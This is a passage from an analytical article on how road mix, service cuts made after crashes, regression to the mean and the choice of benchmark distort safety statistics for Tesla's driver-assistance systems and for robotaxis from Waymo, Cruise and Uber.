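The rate on other roads is then 2.01 times as high, or 44.9. With the larger study's mix of 28% freeway and 72% other roads, Autopilot's overall rate is 38.6. The same adjustment raises the manual driving rate only from 48.8 to 49.5, because those drivers' mix was already close to 28% freeway. Autopilot's advantage for the quarter shrinks from 51% to 22%. Averaged over all 11 quarters, it shrinks from 43% to 10%, and in two quarters of 2019 Autopilot came out slightly worse than manual driving.

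The 10% depends heavily on the ratio of 2.01, which came from other cars and drivers several years earlier. Tesla counted crashes in which an airbag or another active restraint deployed, but Goodall used a broader category because Tesla described its own as covering nearly any crash above about 12 mph. The same study's ratio for airbag crashes, about 0.9, would leave Autopilot with an average advantage of around 47%, but that ratio rests on nine or ten crashes. The ratio for crashes of all kinds is 3.4, which would make Autopilot's rate about 30% higher than that of manual driving. Tesla's own fleet had a ratio of about 3.5 in 2025, which would give a similar result if it held in those earlier years. The 10% is therefore a rough estimate, but the difference in roads was big enough that it could account for the whole 43%.

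The road mix has other weaknesses. The MIT cars drove mostly around Boston, Goodall had figures for them only up to early 2018, and some roads with a 55 mph limit aren't freeways. Drivers also consider more than road type when deciding whether to use Autopilot. They often switch it off to change lanes or leave a freeway, both of which are riskier than staying in lane, so some selection probably remains in the 10%. Separately, adjusting for the age of Tesla owners, who are concentrated between 50 and 70, raised Goodall's estimated crash rates by about 11%. This matters mainly for comparisons with the general public, because the adjustment assumes drivers are the same ages with Autopilot on and off.

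Tesla had recommended Autopilot for freeways, and drivers chose to use it there, so this mix didn't result from a cut in scope. But the arithmetic is the same, because 93% of the driving was on freeways, which had fewer crashes.

The figures Goodall used are no longer on Tesla's website. In January 2023 Tesla revised its past reports, saying it had found duplicates, invalid mileage records and events in which no restraint deployed. Goodall (2024), in *A note on Tesla's revised safety report crash rates*, compared the versions. Autopilot's crash rates fell by 3.6% on average, but for the first quarter of 2021 the rate for driving without Autopilot rose from 48.8 to 101.6 per 100 million miles. Autopilot's apparent advantage in that quarter grew from 51% to 79%. The revised figures for driving without Autopilot are close to the old ones for Teslas without active safety features, which is odd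 because automatic emergency braking comes on by default at the start of every drive. Goodall couldn't establish the reason from public data.

### What Tesla publishes now

In November 2025 Tesla again changed the basis for its safety figures. The headline figures now cover only Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which also works on city streets but still needs an attentive driver. They exclude Autopilot. Reuters (2026) found that Autopilot's highway miles had lengthened the average distance between crashes. Removing these easier miles made Tesla's record look worse. Its executives had been calling the technology ten times safer than human drivers, and after the change the claim was seven times.

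Tesla now also separates highways from other roads. Philip Koopman, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon, calls this a good start but objects in *New Tesla FSD safety data* (2025) that the company doesn't define "highway" clearly. By early 2026, Tesla reported one major collision per 5.3 million miles with FSD and one per 2.2 million for Teslas that people drove themselves with active safety features, according to Teslarati (2026). Its figure for all American drivers was about one per 660,000 miles, according to Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* (2026). The national figure is the weakest of the three because it includes crashes in which a vehicle needed towing but no airbag went off. Reuters found that this inflated the earlier tenfold claim by a factor of about three. Tesla also derives the national rates for highways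 and other roads by applying the proportions in its own manually driven fleet to the national total, rather than measuring them separately.

The comparison within Tesla's fleet is better, and the European dashboard is detailed enough for anyone to redo it. These figures cover major collisions in North America from January to October 2025. A collision counts as major if an airbag or similar restraint deployed. "Manual" again means Teslas with active safety features.

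| Road class | Share of FSD miles | Share of manual miles | FSD collisions per million miles | Manual collisions per million miles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Highway | 63.1% | 45.7% | 0.118 | 0.213 |
| Arterial | 10.5% | 10.0% | 0.144 | 0.459 |
| Urban collector | 22.1% | 33.0% | 0.383 | 0.760 |
| Local access | 4.3% | 11.3% | 0.597 | 0.999 |
| All roads | 100% | 100% | 0.200 | 0.507 |

Overall, FSD's rate is 61% lower than the rate for manual driving. If its miles had the same mix of roads as manual miles, its rate would be 0.262, or 48% lower. By Kitagawa's method, 29% of the gap comes from the mix of roads and 71% from lower rates on the same class of road. The correction is much smaller than it was for Autopilot because people now use FSD for a lot of city driving.

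The dashboard also shows a shift towards roads where FSD has a higher collision rate. FSD's highway share fell from 68% in 2024 to 63% in 2025, but its overall collision rate still fell by 20%, from 0.251 to 0.200. The shift towards city streets alone added 0.023 to the rate, while changes within road classes subtracted 0.074. With the 2024 mix, the rate would have fallen by 26%. The improvement was on other roads. The highway rate rose by 17%, but with only 29 highway collisions in 2024, this could easily be chance.

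That shift has continued. The non-highway share of FSD miles rose from 36% in Tesla's November 2025 report to 42% in its October 2026 report, according to *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of the company. At the 2025 collision rates for each road type, this change alone would raise the overall rate by about 7%, so part of any recent deterioration may come from more city driving. InsideEVs noted that the average distance between Autopilot crashes had fallen for three quarters in a row by the third quarter of 2025, to 6.36 million miles, but the older reports didn't give the share of miles on each road type, so nobody outside Tesla could tell whether the system was doing worse or people were using it on harder roads.

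Even 48% probably makes FSD look safer than it is. Tesla acknowledges that its fleet comparisons don't control for traffic density, weather, time of day or the complexity of the situation, and that these could affect when drivers switch the system on. Koopman mentions reports that FSD turns itself off in sun glare, which is also dangerous for human drivers. If the driver takes over and crashes more than five seconds later, Tesla counts the crash as manual driving on the same class of road.

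## Why cuts triggered by failures add further bias

If a robotaxi company leaves a district because its depot lease has run out, without looking at the crash record, the cut changes only the mix of work. But Cruise stopped its left turns because of a crash, and Waymo left the freeways because its cars had driven into work zones. A company that cuts work in response to failures drops both dangerous work and work where it was merely unlucky, and it can't tell which is which from a handful of failures.

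### Twenty districts with equal risk

Suppose a company runs robotaxis in 20 districts that have the same amount of traffic and the same risk. Each district expects one crash a quarter, and the counts follow the Poisson distribution. The company closes any district that has three or more crashes in a quarter. An average quarter looks like this, with rounded figures:

| Crashes in the district | Chance | Districts, out of 20 | Crashes in those districts |
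| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 36.8% | 7.4 | 0 |
| 1 | 36.8% | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| 2 | 18.4% | 3.7 | 7.4 |
| 3 or more | 8.0% | 1.6 | 5.3 |

The company closes about 8% of its districts, and those districts had 3.3 crashes each on average. They are no more dangerous than the districts that stay open. If the company had left them open, they could be expected to average one crash each in the next quarter, like the rest.

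The 18.4 districts that stay open had 14.7 crashes, or 0.80 each. If the company recomputes the past quarter's crash rate using only the districts it still serves, the result is 20% below the true rate. The whole gap comes from luck rather than a composition effect, because every district has the same true rate. If the company had picked the districts at random, the remaining ones would have averaged 1.0 crashes each.

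More data won't correct the bias if the company keeps applying the rule. After a year it will have closed 5.7 of the 20 districts on average, though they were no riskier than the 14.3 it kept. No remaining district has had a quarter with more than two crashes, so the recomputed record averages 0.80 in every quarter. As the quarters add up, the confidence interval narrows around 0.80 instead of the true rate.

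### Regression to the mean

Statisticians call this pattern regression to the mean. If someone picks a place because of an extreme result, its next result will usually be less extreme, since part of the first one was luck. Road engineers run into this constantly because they tend to rebuild junctions that have just had many crashes. *Appendix D. Regression to the Mean*, a short note from the Federal Highway Administration (FHWA), advises agencies to average crash counts over three to five years, as long as traffic and road layout haven't changed much. A robotaxi company can hardly do that, because its software changes many times in three years and it can't leave a suspect district open that long to find out whether it is really more dangerous.

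The effect can make a useless repair look very effective. Suppose the company closes its unlucky districts, installs an update that does nothing, and reopens them. Crashes there fall from 3.3 to 1 per quarter, so the update appears to have prevented 70% of them.

Srinivasan, Gross and Bahar (2016), in *Reliability of Safety Management Methods*, ran a similar experiment by simulating ten years of crashes at 500 sites, each with an average of one crash a year. They picked the 50 sites with the most crashes in year five and pretended to treat them. Crashes there fell 30%, from 338 in the first five years to 237 in the last five, although the sites hadn't changed. The drop would have been steeper if they had compared the later years with year five alone, because the first four years were ordinary. At the 100 sites with the fewest crashes in year five, crashes rose by 29% because those low counts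 were also due to chance.

In one real project from the same guide, Connecticut improved the signs on 89 rural curves. A simple comparison showed 42% fewer injury and fatal crashes, but the estimated reduction was 25% with a method that corrected for regression to the mean, traffic and general trends. The simpler method gave the larger benefit in 23 of 31 such pairs of estimates from seven studies. Not all of the difference is due to regression to the mean, because the better method corrected for other factors too.

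Choosing dates can have the same effect as choosing places. The 40 days covered by Waymo's autumn freeway recall begin and end with an incident. If there were no incidents before October, counting from July 29, when passengers returned to freeways, gives 11 incidents in 104 days, a daily rate about 60% lower. The spring recall has the same problem, so comparing the two rates is risky.

### Hauer's correction

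The standard remedy in road safety is the empirical Bayes method, which Ezra Hauer of the University of Toronto explained in *Empirical Bayes Approach to the Estimation of "Unsafety"* (1990). It combines a place's own crash count with what is known about similar places:

estimate = *a* × *E* + (1 − *a*) × *x*, where *a* = *E* ÷ (*E* + *V*)

Here *x* is the number of crashes at the place, and *E* is the average expected number at similar places over the same period. *V* is the variance of the true risks among those places, which excludes random variation in the counts. If the true risks differ a lot, *a* is small and the place's own count gets most of the weight.

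In the 20 districts, *E* is 1 and *V* is 0, because the risks are identical. For a district that has just had three crashes:

*a* = 1 ÷ (1 + 0) = 1

estimate = 1 × 1 + 0 × 3 = 1

The formula correctly gives the count no weight, because when all the districts are known to be equally risky, a bad quarter in one is no evidence that it is riskier than the others.

Real districts differ in risk. Suppose *V* is 0.5 and the true risks follow the gamma distribution that Hauer's method assumes. Then *a* is 0.67, and the estimate for a district with three crashes is 1.67. That district is probably worse than average, but by much less than its count suggests. Under the same closing rule, the company closes 11% of its districts. The remaining districts averaged 0.67 crashes in the quarter just ended, but their true average is 0.89. Removing riskier districts therefore accounts for a third of the apparent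 improvement from 1.0 to 0.67, and luck accounts for the other two thirds.

In Hauer's example, a railway crossing had two crashes in five years, while similar crossings averaged 0.12. The method estimates 0.48 crashes for that crossing, four times the average but only about a quarter of its recorded count. The standard deviation of the estimate also falls, from 1.4 crashes to 0.30.

*V* is hard to estimate. The simplest method is to subtract the mean of the counts across similar places from their variance, since pure Poisson noise has a variance equal to its mean. Hauer did this with about 10,000 crossings and warned that the method needs a very large group. Twenty districts are far too few. Even if their risks were identical, the estimate of *V* would typically be off by about 0.3 in either direction, and the company could easily mistake its unlucky districts for bad ones.

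Waymo had sold freeway rides in only four or five metropolitan areas when it made its 2026 cuts, so there were few similar places to compare. Its failures also came in clusters. The 13 work-zone entries in spring happened on three days. When several cars can enter the same confusing work zone, the counts vary more than Poisson counts would. Treating each car as an independent event then leads to overestimating *V* and trusting the counts too much. Counting work zones instead of cars would help, but it leaves even fewer events.

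A company doesn't have to wait for a statistically convincing number of crashes before it stops its cars from using a road. Engineers can sometimes trace a single crash to a defect, as Cruise did with its left-turn crash, and then only the timing of the crash was luck. But the company should not count a drop in crashes over the following months as evidence that closing the road was right.

### Keeping the past or deleting it

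After a cut, a company has to decide what to do with the events and exposure it already recorded for the work it dropped.

If it keeps both, as Waymo does in its lifetime totals, the overall rate for the 20 districts stays at about 1.0, the correct value. The total still combines the old and new mixes of work, so a composition effect remains wherever the districts differ. Regression to the mean also slightly distorts comparisons between the quarter before a cut and the quarter after it. Quarters in which at least one district closes average 1.05 crashes per district, so the next quarter looks about 4% better even if safety hasn't changed.

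The larger distortion from this practice is in the closed districts' own figures. If an open district starts with a quarter of 3.3 crashes, its recorded average will typically fall to about 1.6 a quarter after a year, because ordinary quarters follow the bad one, while a closed district's average stays at 3.3. In the extreme case, work stops at its first failure. Dividing that one failure by the exposure up to that point gives too high a rate 63% of the time, and a rate more than 44% too high half the time. Cruise's figure of 0.81 incidents per 100,000 left turns comes from roughly this kind of stopping, so the true rate was more likely below it than above.

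Deleting the closed districts' past events and exposure gives the 0.80. Deletion can make the estimate less accurate, though there is a reasonable argument for it. Passengers want to know about the districts where they can ride, and where districts differ, the old overall rate overstates the risk in those that remain. In the example with *V* at 0.5, the true rate in the open districts is 0.89. Keeping all the data gives 1.0, which is 0.11 too high, while deleting gives 0.67, which is 0.22 too low and doubles the error.

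The error arises because the company uses the same crashes to decide which districts to close and to measure the crash rate in those that remain. Counting only crashes after the decision avoids this. If the company closes districts on April 1 and counts only from that day, the remaining districts will average 0.89, at least until it closes more. It could also delete the closed districts' past data without bias if it had chosen those districts for a reason unrelated to their crashes.

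*We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) reports Koopman's proposal for another kind of deletion. He says companies should "reset the odometer" after a major software update, because an update could make the cars much more dangerous overnight. A reset discards the records of lucky and unlucky districts alike, so it doesn't favour the lucky ones. The new record is unbiased but contains little data, and it misleads only if someone compares it with the bad months that prompted the update.

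### Closed work stops producing data

If a district has three crashes in its only quarter of driving, the 95% interval for its crash rate is 0.6 to 8.8 per quarter, so the district could be fairly safe or very dangerous. If the company closes it and drives in the other districts for another year, it will know their average rate to within about 25%. The interval for the closed district will still be 0.6 to 8.8, and it will describe software that the company has since replaced.

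The company is also more likely to correct some mistakes than others. It keeps driving in a dangerous district that has a lucky quarter, so it will probably discover the danger later. But if it closes an ordinary district after an unlucky quarter, it gets no further driving data there to correct the mistake. A company that reacts to every bad quarter therefore collects a growing list of places it believes are dangerous, with little evidence about any of them.

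Something like this happened to Uber after one of its test cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, on March 18, 2018. Uber's fleet had driven that route about 50,000 times, according to the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. The company stopped testing on all public roads the next day and resumed on December 20. When the agency completed its report about a year later, Uber was still testing only on a one-mile loop near its Pittsburgh headquarters, at a maximum of 25 mph, down from 45 mph before the crash.

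Uber had also repaired the software. The old version held back for a second when it detected an emergency, and it wouldn't brake hard if even maximum braking couldn't prevent the crash. The new version brakes at once, even if it can only soften the impact. This change might make the car brake hard for things that aren't there, but Uber told NTSB that it had seen no increase in false alarms at its then-current maximum speed of 25 mph. The car in Tempe had been doing about 44 mph shortly before it hit the pedestrian. Driving around the loop could show that the repair caused no trouble at low speed, but it gave no direct evidence about false alarms on faster roads, where braking hard for nothing is more dangerous.

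### Companies that left the road

Whole companies can also drop out of the record. In *Rise of the machines*, a July 2026 study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger wrote that two crashes were enough to reduce public confidence and shut down the programmes involved. One was Uber's crash in Tempe. The other happened in San Francisco on October 2, 2023, when a human driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which then dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet while pulling over.

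Neither programme ended quite so directly. Uber kept its self-driving unit for more than two and a half years after the Tempe crash, then sold it to a startup, Aurora. By then the unit was costing about $500 million a year, investors were pressing Uber to reconsider, and the unit had been through a damaging lawsuit brought by Waymo (Chapman and Hull, *Uber sells self-driving vehicle unit to Aurora*, 2020). General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis 14 months after the San Francisco crash, citing the time and money needed to expand and growing competition (GM, 2024). Its statement didn't mention the crash, but GM may have been reluctant to do so. California regulators had meanwhile fined Cruise after concluding that it had not been fully truthful about the crash, which probably made the business less attractive.

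Closures bias the record of the companies that remain whenever a crash makes closure more likely, even if companies also close for other reasons. Suppose several equally safe companies would average one grave crash each over some period, and each quits as soon as it has one. About 37% of them will get through the period without one. The remaining companies' combined record will show no grave crashes, however dangerous the cars were.

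Some evidence suggests that Cruise's record really was worse than Waymo's. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) compared crashes per mile on San Francisco's streets up to August 2023, before Cruise's worst crash. Driverless Waymos crashed less often than human Uber drivers, and driverless Cruise cars crashed more often. The samples were too small to establish firmly whether either system was safer than people.

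Cruise had claimed 65% fewer collisions than human ride-hail drivers over its first million driverless miles. It used a different human crash rate, one per 15,414 miles, which Chen and Shladover suspected was too high because the researchers who calculated it might have counted some crashes twice. Teoh and colleagues later judged that 35% of Cruise's reported crashes were, or might have been, serious enough for a reasonable person to call the police, compared with 18% to 19% for other operators. These figures are shares of crashes, not rates per mile, so they don't show that Cruise's cars crashed more often.

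Most studies of crash rates cover only the operators that publish their mileage. Teoh and colleagues could calculate a rate only for Waymo, whose driverless cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers, and they limited the result to the vehicles they had studied. An IIHS spokesperson told Zipper that there wasn't enough data on Tesla's or Zoox's robotaxi services to draw conclusions. Uber's test miles wouldn't have entered a driverless record in any case, because a human operator sat behind the wheel, but Cruise's driverless miles would have.

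Cruise can also drop out of an analysis by accident. In the federal crash files, Waymo enters "None" as the type of operator for a driverless car, while Cruise entered a remote operator. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that filtering the 2021–2024 crashes for "None" leaves 456 crashes, 455 of them Waymo's. Including remote operators adds 120, all from other companies. A researcher who used the obvious filter could therefore publish findings about driverless cars in general that were based almost entirely on Waymo.

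This matters a great deal for claims about robotaxis in general. Zipper quotes The Economist as writing that "robotaxis have fewer accidents than human drivers", but the evidence for that comes mostly from one company. A city deciding whether to admit a new operator would want to know how all operators had done in their early years, including those that gave up. The record of the most successful one is a poor guide to that. Some findings may apply to other operators. Jang compared types of crash, which doesn't require mileage data, and found that automated cars in the more serious rear-end crashes were nearly always the ones hit from behind. They hit another vehicle from behind 0.12 times as often as they were hit. Without the dominant operator the ratio was similar, at 0.14, but its interval ran from 0 to 0.45. This comparison can't show whether the other companies' cars crash more or less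 often than human drivers do.

The missing companies matter much less for a claim about Waymo, because Cruise's crashes are weak evidence of how Waymo's cars drive. Someone who picks Waymo because it has done best could still be picking a lucky company, but its injury record is long enough that luck probably has little effect. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles over 271.3 million driverless miles, or about 182 crashes, compared with 1,023 at its human benchmark rate of 3.77. Suppose, pessimistically, that robotaxi companies are on average no safer than that benchmark, and that their true rates vary with a standard deviation of half the average. Hauer's formula then gives *a* as 0.004 and raises Waymo's 182 crashes to only 185.

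For deaths, by contrast, Waymo's own count gets only 28% of the weight under the same assumption about how much companies vary. The rest of the estimate comes from whatever one assumes about robotaxi companies in general. Zipper counted two fatal crashes in Waymo's first 127 million miles or so, neither directly Waymo's fault, while average American drivers would have had about 1.6 deaths over the same distance.

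## What a human benchmark matched to the same roads corrects

Luck explains very little of Waymo's low injury rate, but easier roads could explain more of it. To address this, the company compares its rate with a human benchmark reweighted by where its cars drive.

Human crash rates vary widely by place. Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026) reports that on surface streets, human drivers in Memphis were involved in fatal crashes 8.4 times as often per mile as drivers in Boston. A national average overstates the danger of Boston's streets and understates that of Memphis's, each by a factor of about three.

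### From a county average to map cells

Waymo starts with its county benchmarks, limited to passenger vehicles on surface streets. The benchmarks' correction for unreported injury crashes comes from a federal study, which estimated that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Each benchmark covers a whole county, but robotaxis concentrate their miles where passengers want rides, which tends to be in the denser parts.

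Chen, Scanlon and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Benchmarks*, corrected for this. The authors, all at Waymo, divided three counties into map cells of about half a square mile and calculated a human crash rate for each cell. They then averaged those rates, weighting each cell by Waymo's mileage there instead of human mileage:

matched benchmark = Σ *m*ᵢ*h*ᵢ ÷ Σ *m*ᵢ

Here *m*ᵢ is Waymo's mileage in cell *i*, and *h*ᵢ is the human crash rate in that cell.

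Suppose a city has only two cells. The rates below are crashes per million miles.

| | Human miles | Human crashes | Human rate | Robotaxi miles | Robotaxi crashes | Robotaxi rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Downtown | 10 million | 80 | 8.0 | 3 million | 5 | 1.7 |
| Residential | 40 million | 80 | 2.0 | 1 million | 1 | 1.0 |
| Both | 50 million | 160 | 3.2 | 4 million | 6 | 1.5 |

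People do most of their driving in the residential cell, while the robotaxis do most of theirs downtown. The matched benchmark is therefore much higher than the city average:

(3 × 8.0 + 1 × 2.0) ÷ 4 = 6.5

The robotaxis have 53% fewer crashes per mile than the city average and 77% fewer than the matched benchmark.

Now the company closes downtown after a bad crash, and its cars keep driving in the residential cell at 1.0 crashes per million miles. Against the old city average, they have 69% fewer crashes, so the closure looks like an improvement. But the matched benchmark falls to 2.0, and the cars' advantage shrinks from 77% to 50%, because downtown was the cell where the cars did best compared with people.

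Reweighting the human benchmark to match the roads Waymo drives raised the human rate of police-reported crashes in San Francisco by 38%, from 5.86 to 8.08 per million miles. It raised the rate by 14% in the county around Phoenix and by 21% in Los Angeles County. Waymo's first 100,000 driverless miles in San Francisco were mostly in the Sunset, a southwestern district where people crash less often, and the matched benchmark was then below the city average. It rose above the average as the service spread towards the busier northeast. If Waymo retreated to the Sunset after a failure, a benchmark recalculated for the new miles would fall again.

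Half a square mile can still contain both a fast arterial road and many quiet side streets. If a company keeps its cars off the arterial, or away from one bad junction, the human crash rate for that cell still includes the crashes there. Smaller cells would help, but the federal traffic data don't cover local roads in enough detail, and police often record crash locations imprecisely. Chen and colleagues warn that coarse cells may pull the benchmark back towards the county average.

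### Waymo's figures by city

The latest figures on Waymo's safety page run to the end of June 2026. The table shows crashes with any reported injury per million miles.

| Area | Driverless miles (millions) | Waymo | Matched human benchmark | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
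| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |
| All five | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

Waymo also reports 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag deployed.

These percentages depend partly on the two adjustments to the human data. When Waymo adopted the reweighting in October 2024, it reported in its release notes that the change raised the injury benchmark by 29%. If the effect is about the same today, Waymo's 82% would be 77% without the reweighting. It would be 74% without the correction for unreported crashes, and 66% without either adjustment. The correction for unreported crashes is probably the less reliable of the two, because it applies one national estimate to every city, and Waymo acknowledges that reporting may vary from place to place. The RAVE checklist by Scanlon and colleagues recommends this kind of sensitivity analysis and, where doubt remains,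 leaning towards underestimating the automated system's safety.

Anyone can check the reweighting, because Waymo publishes its own miles, the human miles and the human crashes for every map cell.

### The insurance institute's study

Teoh and colleagues at IIHS, a research body funded by car insurers, tested Waymo's claim with a different method. Robotaxi companies had to report almost any contact with another vehicle or object, while people often don't call the police even after a real crash. Waymo adjusts for this difference by scaling up the number of human crashes. The IIHS researchers instead removed some crashes from the robotaxi list.

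The three researchers collected the companies' reports to NHTSA from July 2021 to December 2024 and removed duplicates, events off public roads and events that weren't really crashes, which left 736 crashes. They read the descriptions and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors or well-known company name. Even with doubtful cases counted as reportable, only 159 crashes met this standard, and 64 of those involved driverless Waymos.

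Waymo's driverless cars covered about 50 million miles in that time and had 1.28 police-reportable crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas. Waymo's rate was therefore 68% lower, with a 95% interval from 60% to 75%. Its injury-crash rate was 81% lower, although seven more Waymo crashes had injuries of unknown severity or no injuries that anyone could confirm. Nearly half of the Waymos that crashed were empty, so fewer people could be hurt.

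The comparison is weakest in its judgement of what a reasonable person would report. To check that judgement, the researchers looked for signs of police involvement in the companies' reports. They found them in 68% of the crashes they had called reportable, 42% of the doubtful ones and 16% of those they had excluded. The excluded group was so large that these shares add up to about 180 crashes with police involvement, more than the 159 they had called reportable. If the same shares held for Waymo's driverless crashes, counting crashes with police involvement instead would give a difference of about 59%. That may be too harsh on Waymo, since police might come to a minor bump with a driverless car when they wouldn't come to the same bump between two ordinary cars.

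The IIHS study also made a cruder comparison between Waymo and everyone driving in the surrounding urban area, without reweighting. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, based on two crashes.

The San Francisco result depends heavily on which human drivers Waymo is compared with. The urban area in the study includes Oakland and other places around the bay where Waymo wasn't driving, and human drivers across the whole area had 2.40 police-reported crashes per million miles. Chen and colleagues' reweighted rate for the city was 8.08. Against that benchmark, the Waymo rate that IIHS calculated would be 81% lower instead of 35%. The comparison is rough because the two studies cover different years and IIHS didn't limit the human side to passenger vehicles, but it shows how much the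 choice of area can change a benchmark.

IIHS did its own analysis, but the crash descriptions and mileage both came from Waymo. Two of the three researchers had also worked with Waymo staff on the RAVE checklist. The study is a good check on Waymo's method but a weaker one on its data.

### Closing a district or leaving a city

A matched benchmark remains a fair comparison when a company stops driving in a district. The cars add no more miles there, so the district gets less weight in the human benchmark too. Waymo's lifetime total still includes the district's past crashes and miles, and the benchmark's weights still reflect those miles, so the two sides match. An evaluator examining a single quarter has to recalculate the weights for that quarter.

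The overall percentage can still change even if the cars drive the same way. If Waymo had never operated in Los Angeles, where its advantage is smallest, and its results in the other four areas were unchanged, its overall reduction in injury crashes would be 85% instead of 82%. Without San Francisco instead, it would be 73%. Each figure is a fair comparison with human drivers in the areas it covers, but a company could raise its overall figure by leaving the cities where it does relatively badly.

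### Freeways

Waymo's human benchmark excludes freeways. If the company also excludes its own freeway crashes and miles, its 2026 freeway failures and the pauses that followed do not affect the comparison.

It is less clear whether Waymo excludes freeway miles from its 271.3 million total. Waymo says it focuses on surface streets because it has few freeway miles so far, but it describes the total as miles its cars drove without a human driver and doesn't mention removing freeway miles. It also doesn't mention them in its release notes up to September 2025, which is unsurprising because it began selling freeway trips two months later.

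If freeway miles are in the total, they make the surface-street rate look too low. In a pessimistic case, 10% of the miles are freeway miles and none of the injury crashes happened on freeways. Removing those miles raises Waymo's rate from 0.67 to 0.74, and the reduction from the human benchmark falls from 82% to 80%. The true freeway share is probably below 10%, because 10% would be 27 million miles, nearly a fifth of the miles Waymo drove between October 2025 and June 2026, and its cars were off the freeways for more than a month of that period.

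The RAVE checklist uses freeways as its example. If an automated fleet drives only on surface streets, Scanlon and colleagues suggest limiting the human data to surface streets. If the fleet also drives a little on freeways, researchers can reweight the human rate to the same mix or compare the two kinds of road separately. Waymo says it will separate them once it has enough freeway miles, but the pause delays that.

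Waymo's totals also allow a rough check on the spring of 2026, when it suspended service in some cities because of floods and stopped driving on freeways. Waymo's *From the road* (2026) stressed how consistent its results had been while its operating area changed. But about four fifths of the miles in the June total were already in the March total, so the lifetime figure could hardly have changed much. Subtracting the March total from the June total isolates April to June. The benchmark implies about 160 injury crashes for those months, and Waymo had just under 30. Because Waymo rounds its percentages, the reduction could be from about 80% to 86%, assuming it didn't revise its earlier data.

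The surface-street record therefore didn't change dramatically in the quarter when the cuts were made. With fewer than 30 crashes, though, no one could detect a moderate improvement or decline.

### Hours of the day

The human mileage on Waymo's safety page is an annual average, so the company can't use it to match the human benchmark to the times of day its cars drive. At the moment this probably makes Waymo look worse in the comparison, because its cars do more of their driving late at night, when people crash more.

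A curfew would have the opposite effect. If Waymo stopped driving between midnight and 4 a.m., its crash rate would fall by about 15% under the earlier assumptions about night driving. The annual human benchmark would not change, so the published reduction would rise from 82% to about 85%.

Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues show how to correct for this in *Do time of day and day of week matter*. They combined the counties' crash and mileage data with detailed traffic volumes from the company Inrix to calculate human crash rates by hour and by weekday or weekend. People who drove in the same places and at the same times as Waymo would have crashed 1.41 to 1.71 times as often as the average driver, depending on the kind of crash. Over 127 million miles, Waymo had 82% fewer injury crashes than that benchmark and 90% fewer serious or fatal ones. Slightly more than half of the injury crashes it avoided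 would have happened between 8 p.m. and 4 a.m.

With this method, a curfew removes the night hours from both sides of the comparison, so the reduction stays at about 82% if Waymo's advantage is the same at all hours. But the study covers driving only up to September 2025, and the safety page's figures still use the annual average.

### Storms

Weather is harder to match. Chen and colleagues note that Waymo's cars don't operate when fog, rain or blowing sand exceeds certain limits, and that there are no data on how far people drive in such conditions. The human benchmark therefore includes crashes in weather too severe for Waymo's cars to operate.

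It is possible to estimate how much this could matter. Suppose the hours when Waymo pauses hold 1% of human miles and 3% of human injury crashes, so that people crash about three times as often per mile as usual. The human rate in the remaining hours is then 0.97 ÷ 0.99, or 98%, of the published benchmark:

1 − 0.18 ÷ 0.98 = 0.816

Waymo's 82% becomes 81.6%.

Data from the IIHS study suggest that the real effect can't be much larger in the cities it covered, where only 4.9% of human crashes happened on wet roads. Removing those crashes from the human benchmark while keeping all the miles would overcorrect even if Waymo had never driven on a wet road, and the reduction would still be 81%. Waymo does drive in ordinary rain, and two of its 64 crashes in the study happened on wet roads. These cities are mostly dry, so a company in a rainier or snowier city would need its own estimate.

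A closure makes the benchmark unfair only if it removes hours in which people crash unusually often or unusually rarely, so a long closure doesn't necessarily have a larger effect than a short one. When Waymo shuts down a city for several days because of flooding, many of the lost hours may be dry and ordinary. Losing those hours reduces the mileage but doesn't bias the rate.

This estimate covers only human drivers. Waymo's cars might have done badly in the storms they didn't drive in, judging by the floods in San Antonio and Atlanta.

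### Turns and other manoeuvres

Cruise could count its own unprotected left turns, but nobody counts the ones human drivers make. Without that count, there is no human crash rate per unprotected left turn, so an evaluator can't remove these turns from the human benchmark the way Waymo removes freeways.

If a company bans its cars from making a dangerous left turn, their crash rate falls, but they still drive through nearly the same map cells. The human benchmark for those cells doesn't fall, because it includes people who still make the turn and sometimes crash. Reweighting the benchmark by location can't correct for this, however small the cells are.

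Waymo's breakdown by crash type suggests how much difference this could make. At the human benchmark rate, its cars would have had 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but they had 15. Excluding all of these crashes from both Waymo's record and the benchmark still leaves an overall reduction of 73%. A ban on one kind of turn would have a much smaller effect than this exclusion, because many of these crashes involve cars going straight.

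The problem is more serious for narrower claims. Waymo reports a 96% reduction in intersection crashes, and in its June update Carol Flannagan, a crash researcher at the University of Michigan, singled out the intersection results as particularly positive. A company could achieve part of such a reduction by having its cars avoid difficult turns. There is no sign that Waymo does this on a large scale, but a crash rate per mile couldn't reveal it.

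### How large a gap would overturn the result

Waymo's injury rate would be no better than the human rate only if the benchmark overstated the human rate by a factor of more than five. If storms were the only source of that error, the hours when Waymo paused service would have to contain about 82% of human injury crashes in 1% of the miles. Even lowering the reduction to 50% would require those hours to contain 64% of the crashes, and nothing in the data comes close to that.

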